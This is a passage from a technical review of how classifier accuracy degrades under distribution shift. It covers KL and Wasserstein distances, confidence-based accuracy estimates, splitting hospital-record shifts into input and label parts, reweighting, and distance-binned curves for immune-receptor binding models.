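| MMD | Yes | Finite with the usual kernels | Usually changes |

Baidya and colleagues included Wasserstein-2 partly because it stays well defined when distributions don't overlap. This made little difference in their study, since two fitted Gaussians always overlap and have a finite KL divergence as long as both covariance matrices can be inverted. It matters when the data aren't approximated this way, because Jensen-Shannon is 0.693 for every group that shares no inputs with the source and so can't rank those groups, whereas Wasserstein-2 can. But Wasserstein-2 also needs a distance between any two inputs, which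 is hard to define for categories such as types of guarantee.

KL and Wasserstein-2 can also rank overlapping groups differently. Suppose the source has two features with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. One group's mean moves by 0.5 on the first feature, and another's by 0.3 on the second. The KL divergences are 0.125 and 4.5 nats, while the Wasserstein-2 distances are 0.5 and 0.3. KL measures a shift relative to how much the feature normally varies, and Wasserstein-2 measures it in the feature's own units. This difference may explain why Llama-3.1-8B is the most distant of the five models by KL but only third by Wasserstein-2.

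### The choice of representation

All these measures depend on how the tester represents the inputs. KL and Jensen-Shannon divergence stay the same under any reversible transformation, but two networks usually keep different information about a text, so switching networks can change every distance and the ranking.

The detector study uses one network's representation to measure distance for all five detectors. A change in style may affect ELECTRA but barely affect DeBERTa's representation. Baidya and colleagues call the network DeBERTa-v3-base, which could mean their trained detector or the original model. If it was the detector, the ELI5 distances are questionable, because DeBERTa's AUROC on that dataset was only about 0.50 to 0.61, close to guessing, while ELECTRA's was between 0.91 and 0.97. The one significant correlation with KL would then be based on a representation that hardly separated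 human from machine text.

Detectors trained on different data also use different cues. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) found that the most influential features differed markedly between datasets, and that detectors with near state-of-the-art accuracy on their own dataset did substantially worse on text from a new domain or language model. A distance computed in one fixed representation can't reflect which cues each detector uses.

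In another experiment, Baidya and colleagues used a different network to represent the texts and trained simpler classifiers on text from each language model in turn. A classifier trained on Qwen2.5-7B text had an AUROC of 0.941 on text from its smaller relative, Qwen2.5-1.5B. One trained on Llama-2-13B text scored 0.992 on text from that model and 0.818 on text from Llama-3.1-8B. The ChatGPT-trained detectors had little difficulty with Llama-3.1-8B, the most distant model from ChatGPT by KL divergence, but it was a hard case for the classifier trained on Llama-2-13B.

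The most direct choice is to measure distance in the representation inside the classifier under test, which leaves out some of what the classifier ignores. Each classifier then has its own horizontal axis, which makes it harder to compare two classifiers' curves. The representation may also have discarded the information that would reveal a harmful shift. Networks such as DANN, one of the loan models, learn to make source and target data look alike, and can succeed while still misclassifying the target data.

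### Image classifiers in 2021: distance against confidence

In *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (2021), Guillory, Shankar and colleagues tested whether distances between distributions could predict the accuracy of image classifiers. They used 12 types of network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They tested these on synthetic shifts, which were corruptions such as blur, and on natural shifts, which came from how people had collected the images. The natural shifts included new photographs, video frames, sketches and artistic renditions.

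Guillory and colleagues fitted a line for each distance, relating the distance to the loss of accuracy on one set of synthetic shifts, and then used the line to predict the loss on new shifts. They did not test KL divergence, but they did test distances based on classifiers trained to separate source from target images, which are closely related to the classifier-based estimate of KL.

They compared the distances with two measures based on confidence, which is the probability that a classifier gives to its chosen class. Average confidence is itself a prediction of accuracy: a classifier that is 80% confident on average should be right 80% of the time. Neural networks tend to be overconfident, so Guillory and colleagues proposed the difference of confidences,

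DoC = average confidence on source − average confidence on target

Suppose a classifier has 76% accuracy and 80% average confidence on source data, and 65% average confidence on the target. Average confidence predicts a target accuracy of 65%. DoC is the drop in average confidence, 15 percentage points, and subtracting it from the source accuracy gives 61%. In their main version, Guillory and colleagues instead used a fitted line to convert DoC into a loss of accuracy, as they did for the distances. For a single classifier, average confidence and DoC rank groups identically, because the source confidence from which DoC is calculated is the same for every group.

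The table gives the average error of the predicted accuracy, as a fraction of all images.

| Prediction from | New synthetic shifts | Natural shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Source accuracy, assuming no loss | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| Average confidence | 0.076 | 0.092 |
| Fréchet distance | 0.039 | above 0.092 |
| MMD | below 0.076 | 0.10 |
| DoC | 0.039 | 0.050 |

Fréchet distance predicted accuracy as well as DoC did on synthetic shifts, but on natural shifts it did worse than average confidence, which needs no fitted line. The classifiers that separated source from target data were not significantly better on natural shifts than assuming no drop in accuracy, possibly because they can separate the two almost as perfectly when the shift is mild as when it is severe.

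Guillory and colleagues give two possible explanations for the difference. The distances may mainly capture information about synthetic shifts, or a line fitted to synthetic shifts may be wrong for natural ones. Under the second explanation, distance could still correctly rank natural shifts of one kind. Either way, a degradation curve measured on blurred photographs is a poor guide to accuracy on sketches at the same distance.

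DoC was worse than average confidence at predicting accuracy for two of the eight synthetic shifts, both of them types of blur, and for one network trained on altered images. On a dataset of images selected to fool ImageNet classifiers, accuracy fell by 0.87 on average and DoC's predictions were off by 0.389. Fitting the line to natural shifts reduced this error to 0.293.

### Estimates from the classifier's predictions since 2025

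In *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025) write that the relation between accuracy and the size of a shift is often inconsistent. They compared 12 measures computed from a classifier's predictions on unlabelled images, using 16 combinations of network and dataset. They scored each measure by R², the share of the variation in accuracy that a fitted line explains.

| Measure | Average R² | Lowest R² |
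|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 0.863 | 0.533 |
| DoC | 0.865 | 0.543 |
| Thresholded confidence | 0.891 | 0.409 |
| Optimal transport | 0.971 | 0.944 |
| Nuclear norm | 0.984 | 0.964 |

Thresholded confidence sets a cut-off so that the share of source examples above it equals the source accuracy. The share of target examples above the same cut-off is the estimate of target accuracy. The optimal transport measure is a Wasserstein distance between the classifier's predicted probabilities and a reference mix of classes, rather than between inputs. Distance can therefore track accuracy closely when the tester measures it on predictions.

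The nuclear norm is the sum of the singular values of a table with one row of predicted probabilities per example. It is high when the predictions are confident and also spread over many classes. For two examples and two classes, with the norm scaled to a maximum of 1, it is 1 if the classifier is certain that the examples belong to different classes, 0.71 if it is certain that both belong to the same class, and 0.5 if it gives every class a probability of 0.5. Average confidence is 1 in the first two cases, so it would not detect a shift that makes a classifier assign everything to one class.

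That advantage becomes a weakness when most examples really do belong to one class. Deng and colleagues found that the nuclear norm and optimal transport became less reliable when the rarest class was less than 0.4 times as common as the most common one, while average confidence and DoC remained reliable. The target loans studied earlier fall below that ratio, with defaults about 0.12 times as common as repayments. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) uses the class frequencies in the training data as the reference for optimal transport. Most of the method's errors were below 0.1, and it was less sensitive than average confidence to changes in the mix of predicted classes.

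Most of this work predicts accuracy, and other performance measures are harder to estimate. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) tested confidence-based methods on 197 shifts in photographs and skin images, with classifiers trained on data in which some classes were rare. Accuracy estimates were off by an average of 10.4 percentage points with DoC and 4.4 with thresholded confidence. The paper's own method adjusts confidence separately for each class and averages several estimates.

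| Performance measure | Error of best earlier method (points) | Error of new method (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4.9 | 3.1 |
| AUROC | 10.3 | 8.1 |
| F1 | 20.6 | 14.8 |
| Recall | 19.4 | 15.8 |
| Precision | 27.3 | 24.1 |

In the loan study, TransCORALNet's recall was 11 points lower on the ten most distant chains than on the full target. An estimate with a typical error of 16 points could easily miss a difference of that size.

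The estimates also tend to be too high. *ODD* (Mishra and Liu, 2025) measured how often an estimate was no higher than the true accuracy, mostly on image data. This was true for average confidence in 10% of cases, DoC in 16% and thresholded confidence in 29%.

Mishra and Liu's alternative builds on an earlier method that trains a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the original on source data and disagree with it as much as possible on target data. If the critic disagrees little on the target data, accuracy there can't have fallen far, provided that the true labels don't differ from the original classifier's predictions more than the critic's do. Mishra and Liu give less weight to disagreement on target examples that resemble source data. Their accuracy estimates were no higher than the true accuracy in 93% of cases, with an average error of 11.9 points, compared with 99% and 15.3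 points for the earlier method. For networks trained in the style of DANN, those percentages fell to 73% and 75%, respectively. Mishra and Liu attribute overestimates on such networks to representations that have lost important information about the target.

A text detector can be confident on unfamiliar domains even when it is often wrong. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) tested a RoBERTa detector on 10,000 texts from ten domains unseen in training. For 99.4% of them, the detector's probability that the text was machine-generated was at most 0.05 or at least 0.95, so its average confidence was at least 94.7%. Confidence on the source can't exceed 100%, so subtracting DoC directly from the source accuracy would predict a loss of at most 5.3 points. But at a usable threshold, the detector labelled most of the human-written texts as machine-generated. If half the texts were human-written,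 its accuracy was below 75%. The paper also notes that the detector looked strong when judged by AUROC.

No estimate from unlabelled data can work for every kind of shift. According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), estimation methods commonly assume that the relation between input and label doesn't change. In the earlier example of changed repayment rules, the error rate doubles but the inputs, predictions and confidences stay the same, so every estimate based on them stays the same too. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) proves a related limit for classifiers that output a set of possible labels. More unlabelled examples give a better estimate of how common each input is, but they can't reveal how the labels have changed without an assumption linking source and target. A small labelled sample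 can reveal such changes without that assumption. If a classifier is right on 70 of 100 labelled examples drawn at random from a group, its accuracy on that group is 70%, give or take about nine points, whatever kind of shift has occurred.

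## Hospital and population records: harmful and harmless shifts

Hospital and population records often include the outcome that a classifier tries to predict, such as whether a patient died or how much a person earned. A tester can therefore compute the KL divergence for the inputs alone and for the inputs and labels together. Subtracting the first from the second gives a measure of how much the relation between input and label has changed.

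### Splitting the divergence into inputs and labels

As noted earlier, the divergence of inputs and labels together has one part for the inputs and one for the labels. This is because the probability of an input x with a label y is the probability of x multiplied by the probability of y given x, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. With g for the group and s for the source,

KL[g(x, y)‖s(x, y)] = KL[g(x)‖s(x)] + Σ g(x) KL[g(y|x)‖s(y|x)]

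where the sum runs over all inputs x. The last term is zero under covariate shift and positive under concept shift.

Suppose a classifier uses only the length of a patient's first stay to predict whether the patient will return to hospital within a month. It predicts a return after long stays and no return after short ones. Hospitals A and B both have more long stays than the source. At hospital A, patients return as often as similar patients in the source. Hospital B runs a follow-up clinic that prevents many returns after long stays.

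| | Source | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of long stays | 50% | 70% | 70% |
| Returns after a long stay | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| Returns after a short stay | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| KL of inputs (nats) | 0 | 0.082 | 0.082 |
| Average KL of labels given inputs (nats) | 0 | 0 | 0.156 |
| KL of class frequencies (nats) | 0 | 0.039 | 0.010 |
| Accuracy | 85% | 83% | 62% |

A degradation curve plotted against the KL divergence of the inputs would place the two hospitals at the same horizontal position, although their accuracies differ by 21 points. Including the labels in the calculation raises hospital B's divergence to 0.238 nats and leaves hospital A's unchanged.

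A large label term doesn't always mean lower accuracy. If 95% of hospital B's long-stay patients returned instead of 50%, the label term would be 0.066 nats and accuracy would rise to 93.5%, because the classifier's prediction for these patients would be right more often.

### Why class frequencies are not enough

Class frequencies are much easier to compare than inputs, because the tester only has to count labels. But in the table, hospital B is closer to the source than hospital A when measured by the KL of class frequencies. The extra long stays raise the return rate at both hospitals, but the clinic at hospital B partly offsets the increase there.

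The KL of class frequencies can be zero under a severe covariate shift. Suppose that 45% of source patients have a 10% risk of returning, 45% have a 90% risk and 10% have a 50% risk. A group of only the patients with a 50% risk has the same 50% return rate as the source, so the KL of its class frequencies is zero. The KL of its inputs is ln 10 ≈ 2.30 nats, and the best possible accuracy falls from 86% on the source to 50% on the group.

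The total divergence is also the sum of the KL divergence between class frequencies and the average KL divergence between input distributions given the label. Under label shift, the second term is zero, so the first equals the total. Under covariate shift, the class frequencies may stay the same, which makes the first term zero.

Accuracy may hardly change even when class frequencies change a lot. In *Beyond the Loss Curve*, Khorasani, Chen and colleagues (2026) computed KL exactly by creating synthetic images of cats, dogs and wild animals with generative models that give each image's exact probability. Changing the mix of classes barely affected accuracy, even at KL divergences where adding noise to the images ruined it.

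Changing the class mix has a small effect because it makes no image much more common. Moving from equal thirds to a 70/20/10 split is a shift of 0.297 nats, but it multiplies the frequency of any image by at most 2.1, so the error rate can rise to at most 2.1 times its original value. One of the study's networks had an error of 2.3% on unshifted images, so its error after this shift could be at most 4.8%. Noise has no such limit, because it produces images that almost never occur in the source data.

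### Predicting deaths across 12 hospitals

Shen, Raji and Chen (2024), in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, compared divergences computed with and without labels on intensive-care records from 12 US hospitals. The task was to predict whether a patient would die, and each hospital supplied 1,500 patients for training and 400 for testing. For every pair of hospitals, they trained a model at one and measured its AUROC at the other, then subtracted the AUROC of a model trained at the test hospital. This comparison uses a different model for each training hospital, rather than the one fixed classifier of a degradation curve, so the quality of the training hospital's data also affects the result.

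To measure distance, they trained a logistic regression to tell the two hospitals' patients apart and converted its probabilities into KL(source‖group), once from the features alone and once with the label added. They also computed a simpler score by averaging, over the training hospital's patients, the logistic regression's probability that each patient came from that hospital. This score is about 0.5 when the hospitals look the same and close to 1 when they are easy to separate.

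The score correlated with the change in AUROC at −0.301 when computed from features alone and at −0.300 when the label was included. Shen and colleagues report that the KL estimates also correlated negatively with the change. Differences between hospitals in age, race, sex and death rates did not correlate significantly with the change in AUROC.

A correlation of −0.30 accounts for only about 9% of the variation in AUROC. A set of 132 independent pairs would give the published p-value of about 0.0005, but each hospital appears in 22 of the pairs. As with the text detectors, the evidence is therefore weaker than the p-value suggests.

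The labels may have added so little for two reasons. First, deaths are rare everywhere, so even the largest difference in death rates, between 1.9% at one hospital and 10% at another, contributes less than 0.09 nats. Second, the method misses many concept shifts. A logistic regression with the label as one more input can detect that similar patients now die more often, but not that a particular feature has become a stronger or weaker sign of death. Detecting that would require products of the label and the features as inputs.

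Training on another hospital's data sometimes helped. At the hospital with the 1.9% death rate, a model trained on data from one other hospital had an AUROC 0.06 higher than the local model. At a third hospital, training on the same outside data lowered AUROC by 0.04. The gain is uncertain because a test set of 400 patients with a 1.9% death rate includes only about eight deaths. For an AUROC of 0.85, the standard error from one such test set would be about 0.09. Shen and colleagues averaged over 25 models and data splits, which reduces this error, but the splits reuse patients from the same hospital.

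The distance was still useful for choosing extra training data. For one hospital whose own data gave an AUROC of 0.842, adding data from the three closest hospitals raised it to 0.855, and adding data from the three most distant lowered it to 0.826.

### Nine TableShift tasks

Kamel, Atienza and colleagues (2026), in *TABMF*, found a much stronger relation between distance and accuracy. They used nine tasks from TableShift, a public benchmark of tabular datasets, each with a source and a shifted population. Their network converts a whole labelled dataset into one list of numbers. For each task, they measured the cosine distance (based on the angle) between the source list and the shifted list, and compared it with the average loss of accuracy in published results.

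| Task | Average loss of accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Student performance (ASSISTments) | 35.2 |
| Home-equity credit (FICO HELOC) | 28.3 |
| College Scorecard | 11.3 |
| Hypertension | 8.2 |
| Hospital readmission | 4.9 |
| Diabetes | 4.5 |
| Food stamps | 2.6 |
| Income | 2.2 |
| Unemployment | 1.9 |

The Spearman correlation between distance and loss was 0.933 for one version of the network and 0.917 for another. With only nine tasks, an approximate 95% interval around 0.933 runs from 0.6 to 0.99, so the relation is probably real but its strength is uncertain. The two correlations differ by no more than the effect of swapping two neighbouring tasks in a perfect ranking. Kamel and colleagues also decline to treat the order of the correlations as proof that one network is better.

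This result doesn't show that KL would rank the tasks equally well, because the distance comes from a learned representation that includes the labels. Including them allows the distance to respond to concept shift, but requires the tester to have target labels. Because the comparison is between tasks, it also doesn't show whether the distance could rank 20 hospitals on one task, where the differences in accuracy may be much smaller.

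### Shifts that are easy to detect but do little harm

The harmless income and readmission shifts mentioned earlier come from experiments in *When to Trust a PFN*, published in November 2026. The classifier was TabPFN, a pretrained network that uses a table of labelled source examples to classify new records. The last column below shows how often a second classifier, trained to tell source records from shifted ones, raised an alarm on batches of 128. The paper set the alarm threshold so that about 5% of unshifted batches would exceed it.

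| Data | Source | Shifted group | Source accuracy | Group accuracy | Batches flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US census income, 1994 | Men | Women | 82.0% | 91.4% | 100% |
| Readmission of diabetes patients | Emergency admissions | Planned admissions | 88.6% | 90.9% | 100% |
| US survey income | One state | Another state | 79.9% | 76.8% | 90% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Original test set | Newly collected set | 79.5% | 67.0% | 50% |
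| Heart disease | Cleveland | Hungary | 82.4% | 66.8% | 100% |

The second classifier is similar to the one used to estimate KL divergence, so a tester would probably find large divergences for the census and readmission groups too, even though accuracy rose on both. The new photographs were harder to detect than either group, but accuracy on them fell by 12 points.

Detection and harm differ because accuracy depends only on the examples that the classifier gets wrong. The paper proves that

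group error − source error = average over the source of (density ratio − 1) × error

where the error is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, and the density ratio covers the input and label together. Every correctly classified example contributes zero, however much more or less common it becomes. In the earlier example, loans from a single bank branch were 0.693 nats from the source, but the error didn't change because the classifier's mistakes were no more common among them.

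The gain on the census data may not mean the classifier became better at telling high earners from low earners. High incomes were rarer among women in 1994, so even a classifier that labelled everyone a low earner would be more accurate on women than on men. Reporting AUROC or recall for both groups would show whether the classifier still separates the classes.

The paper labels a shift harmless if accuracy falls by less than 4.8 points, a threshold based on the noise in 1,280 test examples. The 3.1-point loss in the survey income data therefore counts as harmless, but its 95% interval runs from about zero to six points. The data are too few to rule out a loss that would matter in practice.

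Whether a shift is harmful also depends on how the tester divides the population. In readmission prediction, a shift from emergency to planned admissions raised accuracy by 2.3 points. TableShift instead divides readmission records by where patients were admitted from, and the models in Kamel and colleagues' comparison lost an average of 4.9 points on that split.

Even a detector designed to ignore harmless shifts can raise false alarms on them. The paper's own detector briefly retrains the last layers of the network to contradict its original predictions on the new data while staying accurate on labelled source data. If the retrained network can do both easily, the detector raises an alarm. On the planned admissions, it wrongly raised an alarm for 92% of batches with TabPFN and 100% with another network. The paper attributes such false alarms to large changes among records that the network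 classifies correctly.

### Reweighting the source to separate the causes

With labels for both populations, a tester can estimate in four steps how much of a performance loss comes from a change in the inputs and how much from concept shift.

1. Estimate the density ratio of group to source for each labelled source example held back from training, usually with a classifier that separates the two populations.
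2. Use the ratios as weights, so that source examples resembling the group count for more.
3. Compute the classifier's weighted accuracy, which is the accuracy expected if only the inputs had shifted.
4. Compare it with the accuracy observed on the group.

At hospitals A and B, long stays get a weight of 0.7/0.5 = 1.4 and short stays get 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. The predicted accuracy is 0.5 × 1.4 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.90 = 83% for both. Hospital A's observed accuracy matches this, but hospital B's is 62%, 21 points lower.

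Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, write the split as

group error − source error = (reweighted error − source error) + (group error − reweighted error)

The first bracket is the effect of covariate shift and the second is the effect of concept shift. At hospital B, the error rises from 15% to 38%. Covariate shift accounts for 2 percentage points of the increase and concept shift for 21.

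A gap is evidence of concept shift only if it is larger than the sampling error. With 400 labelled patients and an accuracy near 83%, the 95% interval is about ±4 points. Hospital B's gap is far outside this range, but a gap of two or three points could be due to chance. Uncertainty in the reweighted accuracy widens the interval further.

The source must also contain the kinds of input found in the group. In another experiment in *When to Trust a PFN*, the source was forest between 2,000 and 2,500 metres and the group was forest above 3,000 metres. Accuracy fell from 90.4% to 6.9%. Elevation was one of the features, so no weighting of the source can reproduce the group. The accuracies don't show whether the relation between terrain and tree type changes with height or the network only lacked examples from high ground. Comparing men with women raises the same difficulty if sex is a feature.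 A tester who removes that feature has to assume that the outcome doesn't depend on sex once the other features are known.

Partial overlap causes trouble as well, because a few source examples then carry most of the weight. A common measure of this is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², where w is an example's weight. With n source examples, it is approximately n divided by the average weight of the group's examples. This average is at least e^KL, because the logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms. Therefore

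effective sample size ≤ n × e^(−KL(group‖source)), approximately

For hospitals A and B, the effective sample size after reweighting can be at most 92% of the number of source examples, and is actually 86%. For a group 3 nats away, 2,000 labelled source patients are equivalent to at most 100 after reweighting. Reweighting is therefore least reliable for the groups furthest from the training distribution, where the tester most wants to explain the drop in performance.

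Poor weights can produce a gap by themselves. Testers often cap the largest weights to keep the estimate stable, but a cap underweights inputs that are rare in the source and common in the group. If the classifier does badly on those inputs, the predicted accuracy will be too high, and part of the covariate shift will look like concept shift. A weighting model that is too simple can have the same effect.

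The tester can check the weights by training a new classifier to separate the reweighted source from the group. If this classifier can still separate them, the weights have left part of the input shift uncorrected. The tester can also resample held-out source records so that their inputs resemble the group's, then run the whole procedure on this artificial group. Its labels still follow the source's relation between input and label, so any gap beyond chance comes from an error in the method.

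Even with good overlap and accurate weights, the gap only measures concept shift relative to the recorded features. If hospital B's patients were sicker in ways that neither hospital recorded, patients with the same record would have different outcomes at the two hospitals, even though the biology of the disease was the same. The classifier would fail whether the cause was unrecorded sickness or a real change in outcomes, but recording the missing feature could solve the problem in the first case, while a real change calls for retraining.

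### When a data error causes the shift

Faulty records can also make reweighting fail. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, published in October 2026, shows this with a model that predicts which users of a music service will cancel their subscriptions. In one scenario, less active users became more common. In another, a failed data join (the step that matches users to their listening records) set the activity of a random half of users to zero. The table shows the average error in the estimated F1.

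| Cause of the shift | Assuming no change | Reweighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| More inactive users | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Failed join | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Reweighting was almost exact when the population changed, but under the failed join it was worse than assuming no change. The join error gave many active users a recorded activity of zero. Reweighting therefore gave more weight to source users who were truly inactive, who were much more likely to cancel. Optimal transport in this table matches each new record to a labelled source record and assumes the label has stayed the same. That assumption suits a recording error but not a change in behaviour.

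In the recorded data, the failed join looks like concept shift because zero activity no longer predicts cancellation as well as before. Users' behaviour hasn't changed, so the right response is to repair the join rather than retrain the model on the faulty records. Before attributing a gap to concept shift, a tester should check for failed joins, missing values, old data and changed codes or units. Differences in how hospitals define or measure a test can cause the same problem.

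When the tester knows about the fault, the paper proposes reproducing it in the labelled source data. For a failed join, this means setting activity to zero for the same share of source users. The tester then reweights the source using only features that the fault didn't affect, and runs the classifier on the altered records. The paper tested this on 12 TableShift datasets with missing values added. Estimated accuracy was off by an average of 3.4 points when no change was assumed, 2.6 with reweighting alone and 1.7 with both steps.

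In a 12-week simulation with the music service's data, the combined method missed a sharp fall in performance in the eighth week, when the share of users cancelling was nearly double that of the week before. The fall occurred even without the deliberately introduced faults, and its cause is unknown.

### Searching for the subgroups behind a fall

Accuracy at hospital B falls by 23 points overall. It falls from 80% to 50% after long stays but remains at 90% after short stays.

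Singh and colleagues designed a two-stage test called SHIFT to find such differences. The tester first sets a minimum subgroup size and the smallest loss that would matter. The first stage then checks whether any subgroup of at least that size has lost more than this amount because of covariate shift, and separately checks for concept shift. Both checks establish only whether such a subgroup exists, which Singh and colleagues say takes less data than identifying everyone in it.

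The two causes need separate tests because they can affect different people. One hospital might have more elderly patients whose outcomes are hard to predict, and also a new treatment that changes outcomes for younger patients with diabetes. The first problem may require more training data on elderly patients, and the second may require an updated model for patients with diabetes.

If the first stage finds a loss, the second searches for a small set of variables that could explain it. For covariate shift, it gives the chosen variables their new frequencies and keeps the other variables' relation to them unchanged. For concept shift, it lets the outcome depend on the patient's original risk and the chosen variables. It then tests whether this limited change accounts for the loss in every subgroup, within the tolerance the tester sets. At hospital B, a change that depends on length of stay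 would pass, since the loss occurs entirely among long-stay patients.

In experiments on real data, Singh and colleagues found interpretable subgroups and used the results to choose corrections that reduced the loss. But the second stage keeps every explanation that the test does not reject. With few records, the test may reject almost nothing, so a long list of explanations can result from a small sample. Singh and colleagues leave it to a human expert to decide which of the listed variables is the real cause.

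## Immune-receptor binding and drug molecules: sorting single examples by distance

Candidate drug molecules and immune receptors often come as one long list rather than in ready-made groups such as hospitals or supply chains. A tester can still draw a degradation curve by measuring each test example's distance from the training data, sorting the examples by distance, and cutting the list into disjoint bins. KL divergence isn't suited to single examples, so these studies measure how closely each example resembles the most similar training examples.

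Sorting single examples by distance finds unfamiliar inputs but misses changes in how common the familiar ones are, which KL can detect. In the earlier guarantor example, a group in which every loan has a guarantor is 0.223 nats from the source. But each of those loans has an exact match in the training data, so its distance to the nearest training example is zero.

### Ten models of receptor binding

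T cells and B cells detect infections through receptors on their surface. A T-cell receptor binds to an epitope, a short protein fragment displayed on another cell. A B-cell receptor, which the cell can also release as an antibody, binds to a larger target called an antigen. Models that predict which receptors bind to which targets could speed up the search for antibodies and cancer treatments, but they often fail on new targets.

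Zheng, Lou and colleagues (2026) developed CaliPPer, whose binning rule appeared earlier. It relates a model's performance to distance and then predicts the model's performance on new data. They tested five T-cell models and five B-cell models, ranging from a random forest to transformers. The T-cell data contain 40,516 receptor-epitope pairs covering 783 epitopes. The B-cell data contain about 18,000 antibody-antigen pairs covering 80 antigen variants, 37 from SARS-CoV-2 and 43 from influenza.

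Zheng and colleagues mainly tested the models with five-fold cross-validation, which trains each model five times on four fifths of the data and scores it on the remaining fifth, a different fifth each time. The training and test parts shared no epitopes in the T-cell data and no antibodies in the B-cell data. The models were also scored on six separate T-cell test sets and three separate B-cell test sets.

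### A distance for each pair

Each pair consists of three amino-acid sequences, or chains. For T cells, these are the epitope and two receptor regions, CDR3α and CDR3β. For B cells, they are the antigen and the antibody's heavy and light chains. The distance calculation has four steps.

1. Compare each chain of the test pair with the same chain of a training pair, and convert the similarity into a distance.
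2. Standardize that distance, so that 0 is the average for the chain within the training data and 1 is one standard deviation above it.
3. Select one of the three standardized distances as the distance between the two pairs.
4. Repeat this for every training pair and average the smallest results, using 50 for T cells and 30 for B cells.

For the long B-cell sequences, similarity s in the first step comes from the edit distance, the number of letters that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one sequence into the other. The distance is ln[0.1 × (1 − s + 0.1)]. For the short T-cell sequences, s comes from a score that treats two amino acids as similar if one often replaces the other in evolution, and the distance is √(1 − s). Both formulas give more weight to differences near the training data, so going from 0% to 10% dissimilar adds about six times as much distance as going from 80%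 to 90%.

The third step gives each chain a weight proportional to σ × C, where σ is the standard deviation of the chain's distances and C is the probability that two random training pairs have the same sequence for that chain. Many training pairs share an epitope but few share a receptor sequence, so the epitope gets by far the largest weight, as the antigen does in the B-cell data. The program multiplies each standardized distance by its weight, finds the chain with the largest product, and uses that chain's distance without the weight.

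Suppose the weights are 2.4 for the epitope and 0.3 for each receptor region. A test pair's receptor closely resembles the one in a training pair, with standardized distances of −1 and −0.5 for its two regions. If the test epitope is unfamiliar, with a distance of 1, multiplying each distance by its weight gives 2.4, −0.3 and −0.15, and the distance between the pairs is 1. If both pairs have the same epitope, with a distance of −3, the products are −7.2, −0.3 and −0.15, and the distance between the pairs is −0.5. An unfamiliar epitope therefore makes a pair distant even when its receptor is familiar, while the distance of a pair with a known epitope depends on the receptor.

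### How performance changes with distance

Zheng and colleagues focus on average precision (AP), which is the mean of the precision values at each true binder when pairs are ranked from highest to lowest score. In cross-validation, AP fell with distance for all ten models. The absolute correlation between a bin's distance and its AP ranged from 0.81 to 0.92 for the T-cell models and from 0.80 to 0.88 for the B-cell models.

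The B-cell correlations were much weaker for AUROC, averaging between 0.28 and 0.58 depending on the model. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to a lack of variation, because AUROC had a standard deviation of only 0.013 across the five folds. But AP had a standard deviation of 0.016 for the same models, which is only slightly higher, and its correlations were still strong. The correlation also depends on variation between bins, so variation between folds is a poor guide to it.

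Class frequency is another possible explanation, because it affects AP much as it affects F1. A model that guesses at random has an AP roughly equal to the share of binders. If that share falls from 30% in the nearest bin to 10% in the farthest, the model's AP falls from about 0.30 to about 0.10, while its AUROC stays at about 0.5.

The share of binders may fall with distance. Zheng and colleagues created non-binding T-cell pairs by matching receptors with epitopes from other pairs, and a true binding pair is more likely than a mismatched one to resemble a known binding pair in all three chains. They acknowledge that class frequency distorts AP for single epitopes but say that the effect averages out over a whole dataset. It does not necessarily average out within bins sorted by distance. Plotting the share of binders in each bin beside the AP would show how much of the decline in AP comes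 from the change in that share.

### How many examples a bin needs

Zheng and colleagues recommend at least 30 labelled examples per bin, with at least eight from the rarer class, to fit a reliable curve. That is a low minimum for judging a single bin. With 8 binders and 22 non-binders, a measured AUROC of 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.11, so its 95% interval runs from roughly 0.53 to 0.97. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 takes about 40 binders and 110 non-binders. A curve fitted through many small bins can be more precise because the bins' errors partly cancel.

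The binning rule doesn't guarantee eight examples of the rarer class in every bin. It makes the bins equal in total size, so if most binders are near the training data, the far bins will have too few. It also never uses fewer than four bins, so 20 binders would average five per bin.

The cross-validation bins were far larger, with about 1,000 T-cell pairs or 450 B-cell pairs in each. But pairs with the same epitope tend to be similarly easy or hard to classify, so 1,000 pairs from a few epitopes are less informative than 1,000 independent pairs. As with the supply chains, a tester should resample whole epitopes when computing an interval.

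### Why bin averages give high correlations

Distance can be a poor guide to whether a single prediction is right, even when the correlation across bins is 0.87. Averaging removes most of the variation between examples in the same bin, which makes the trend easier to see. *A misadventure of the correlation coefficient* (2022) illustrates this with 300 simulated points. The horizontal values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the vertical values follow a line of slope 0.5 with random noise with a standard deviation of 0.7. With these settings, the expected correlation is about 0.20 between single points. Sorting the points into ten bins and averaging each bin raises it to about 0.75 without changing the slope.

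The effect is even stronger with large bins. Suppose a classifier's accuracy falls steadily from 80% in the nearest of eight bins to 60% in the farthest, with 1,000 examples in each. The correlation between distance and accuracy is about −0.98 across bins, but the correlation between a single example's distance and whether the classifier gets it right is about −0.14.

AUROC and AP can only be computed on a set of examples, so a tester who uses them has to group examples into bins. But a correlation from bins of 1,000 can't be compared with one from bins of 35, because smaller bins are noisier and would give a weaker correlation even if the underlying decline were the same. The slope of the fitted line is easier to compare because bin size affects it much less.

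### Predicting performance on new data

To predict performance from distance, Zheng and colleagues fit a curve to labelled bins:

performance = a × e^(−bd) + c + βp̄

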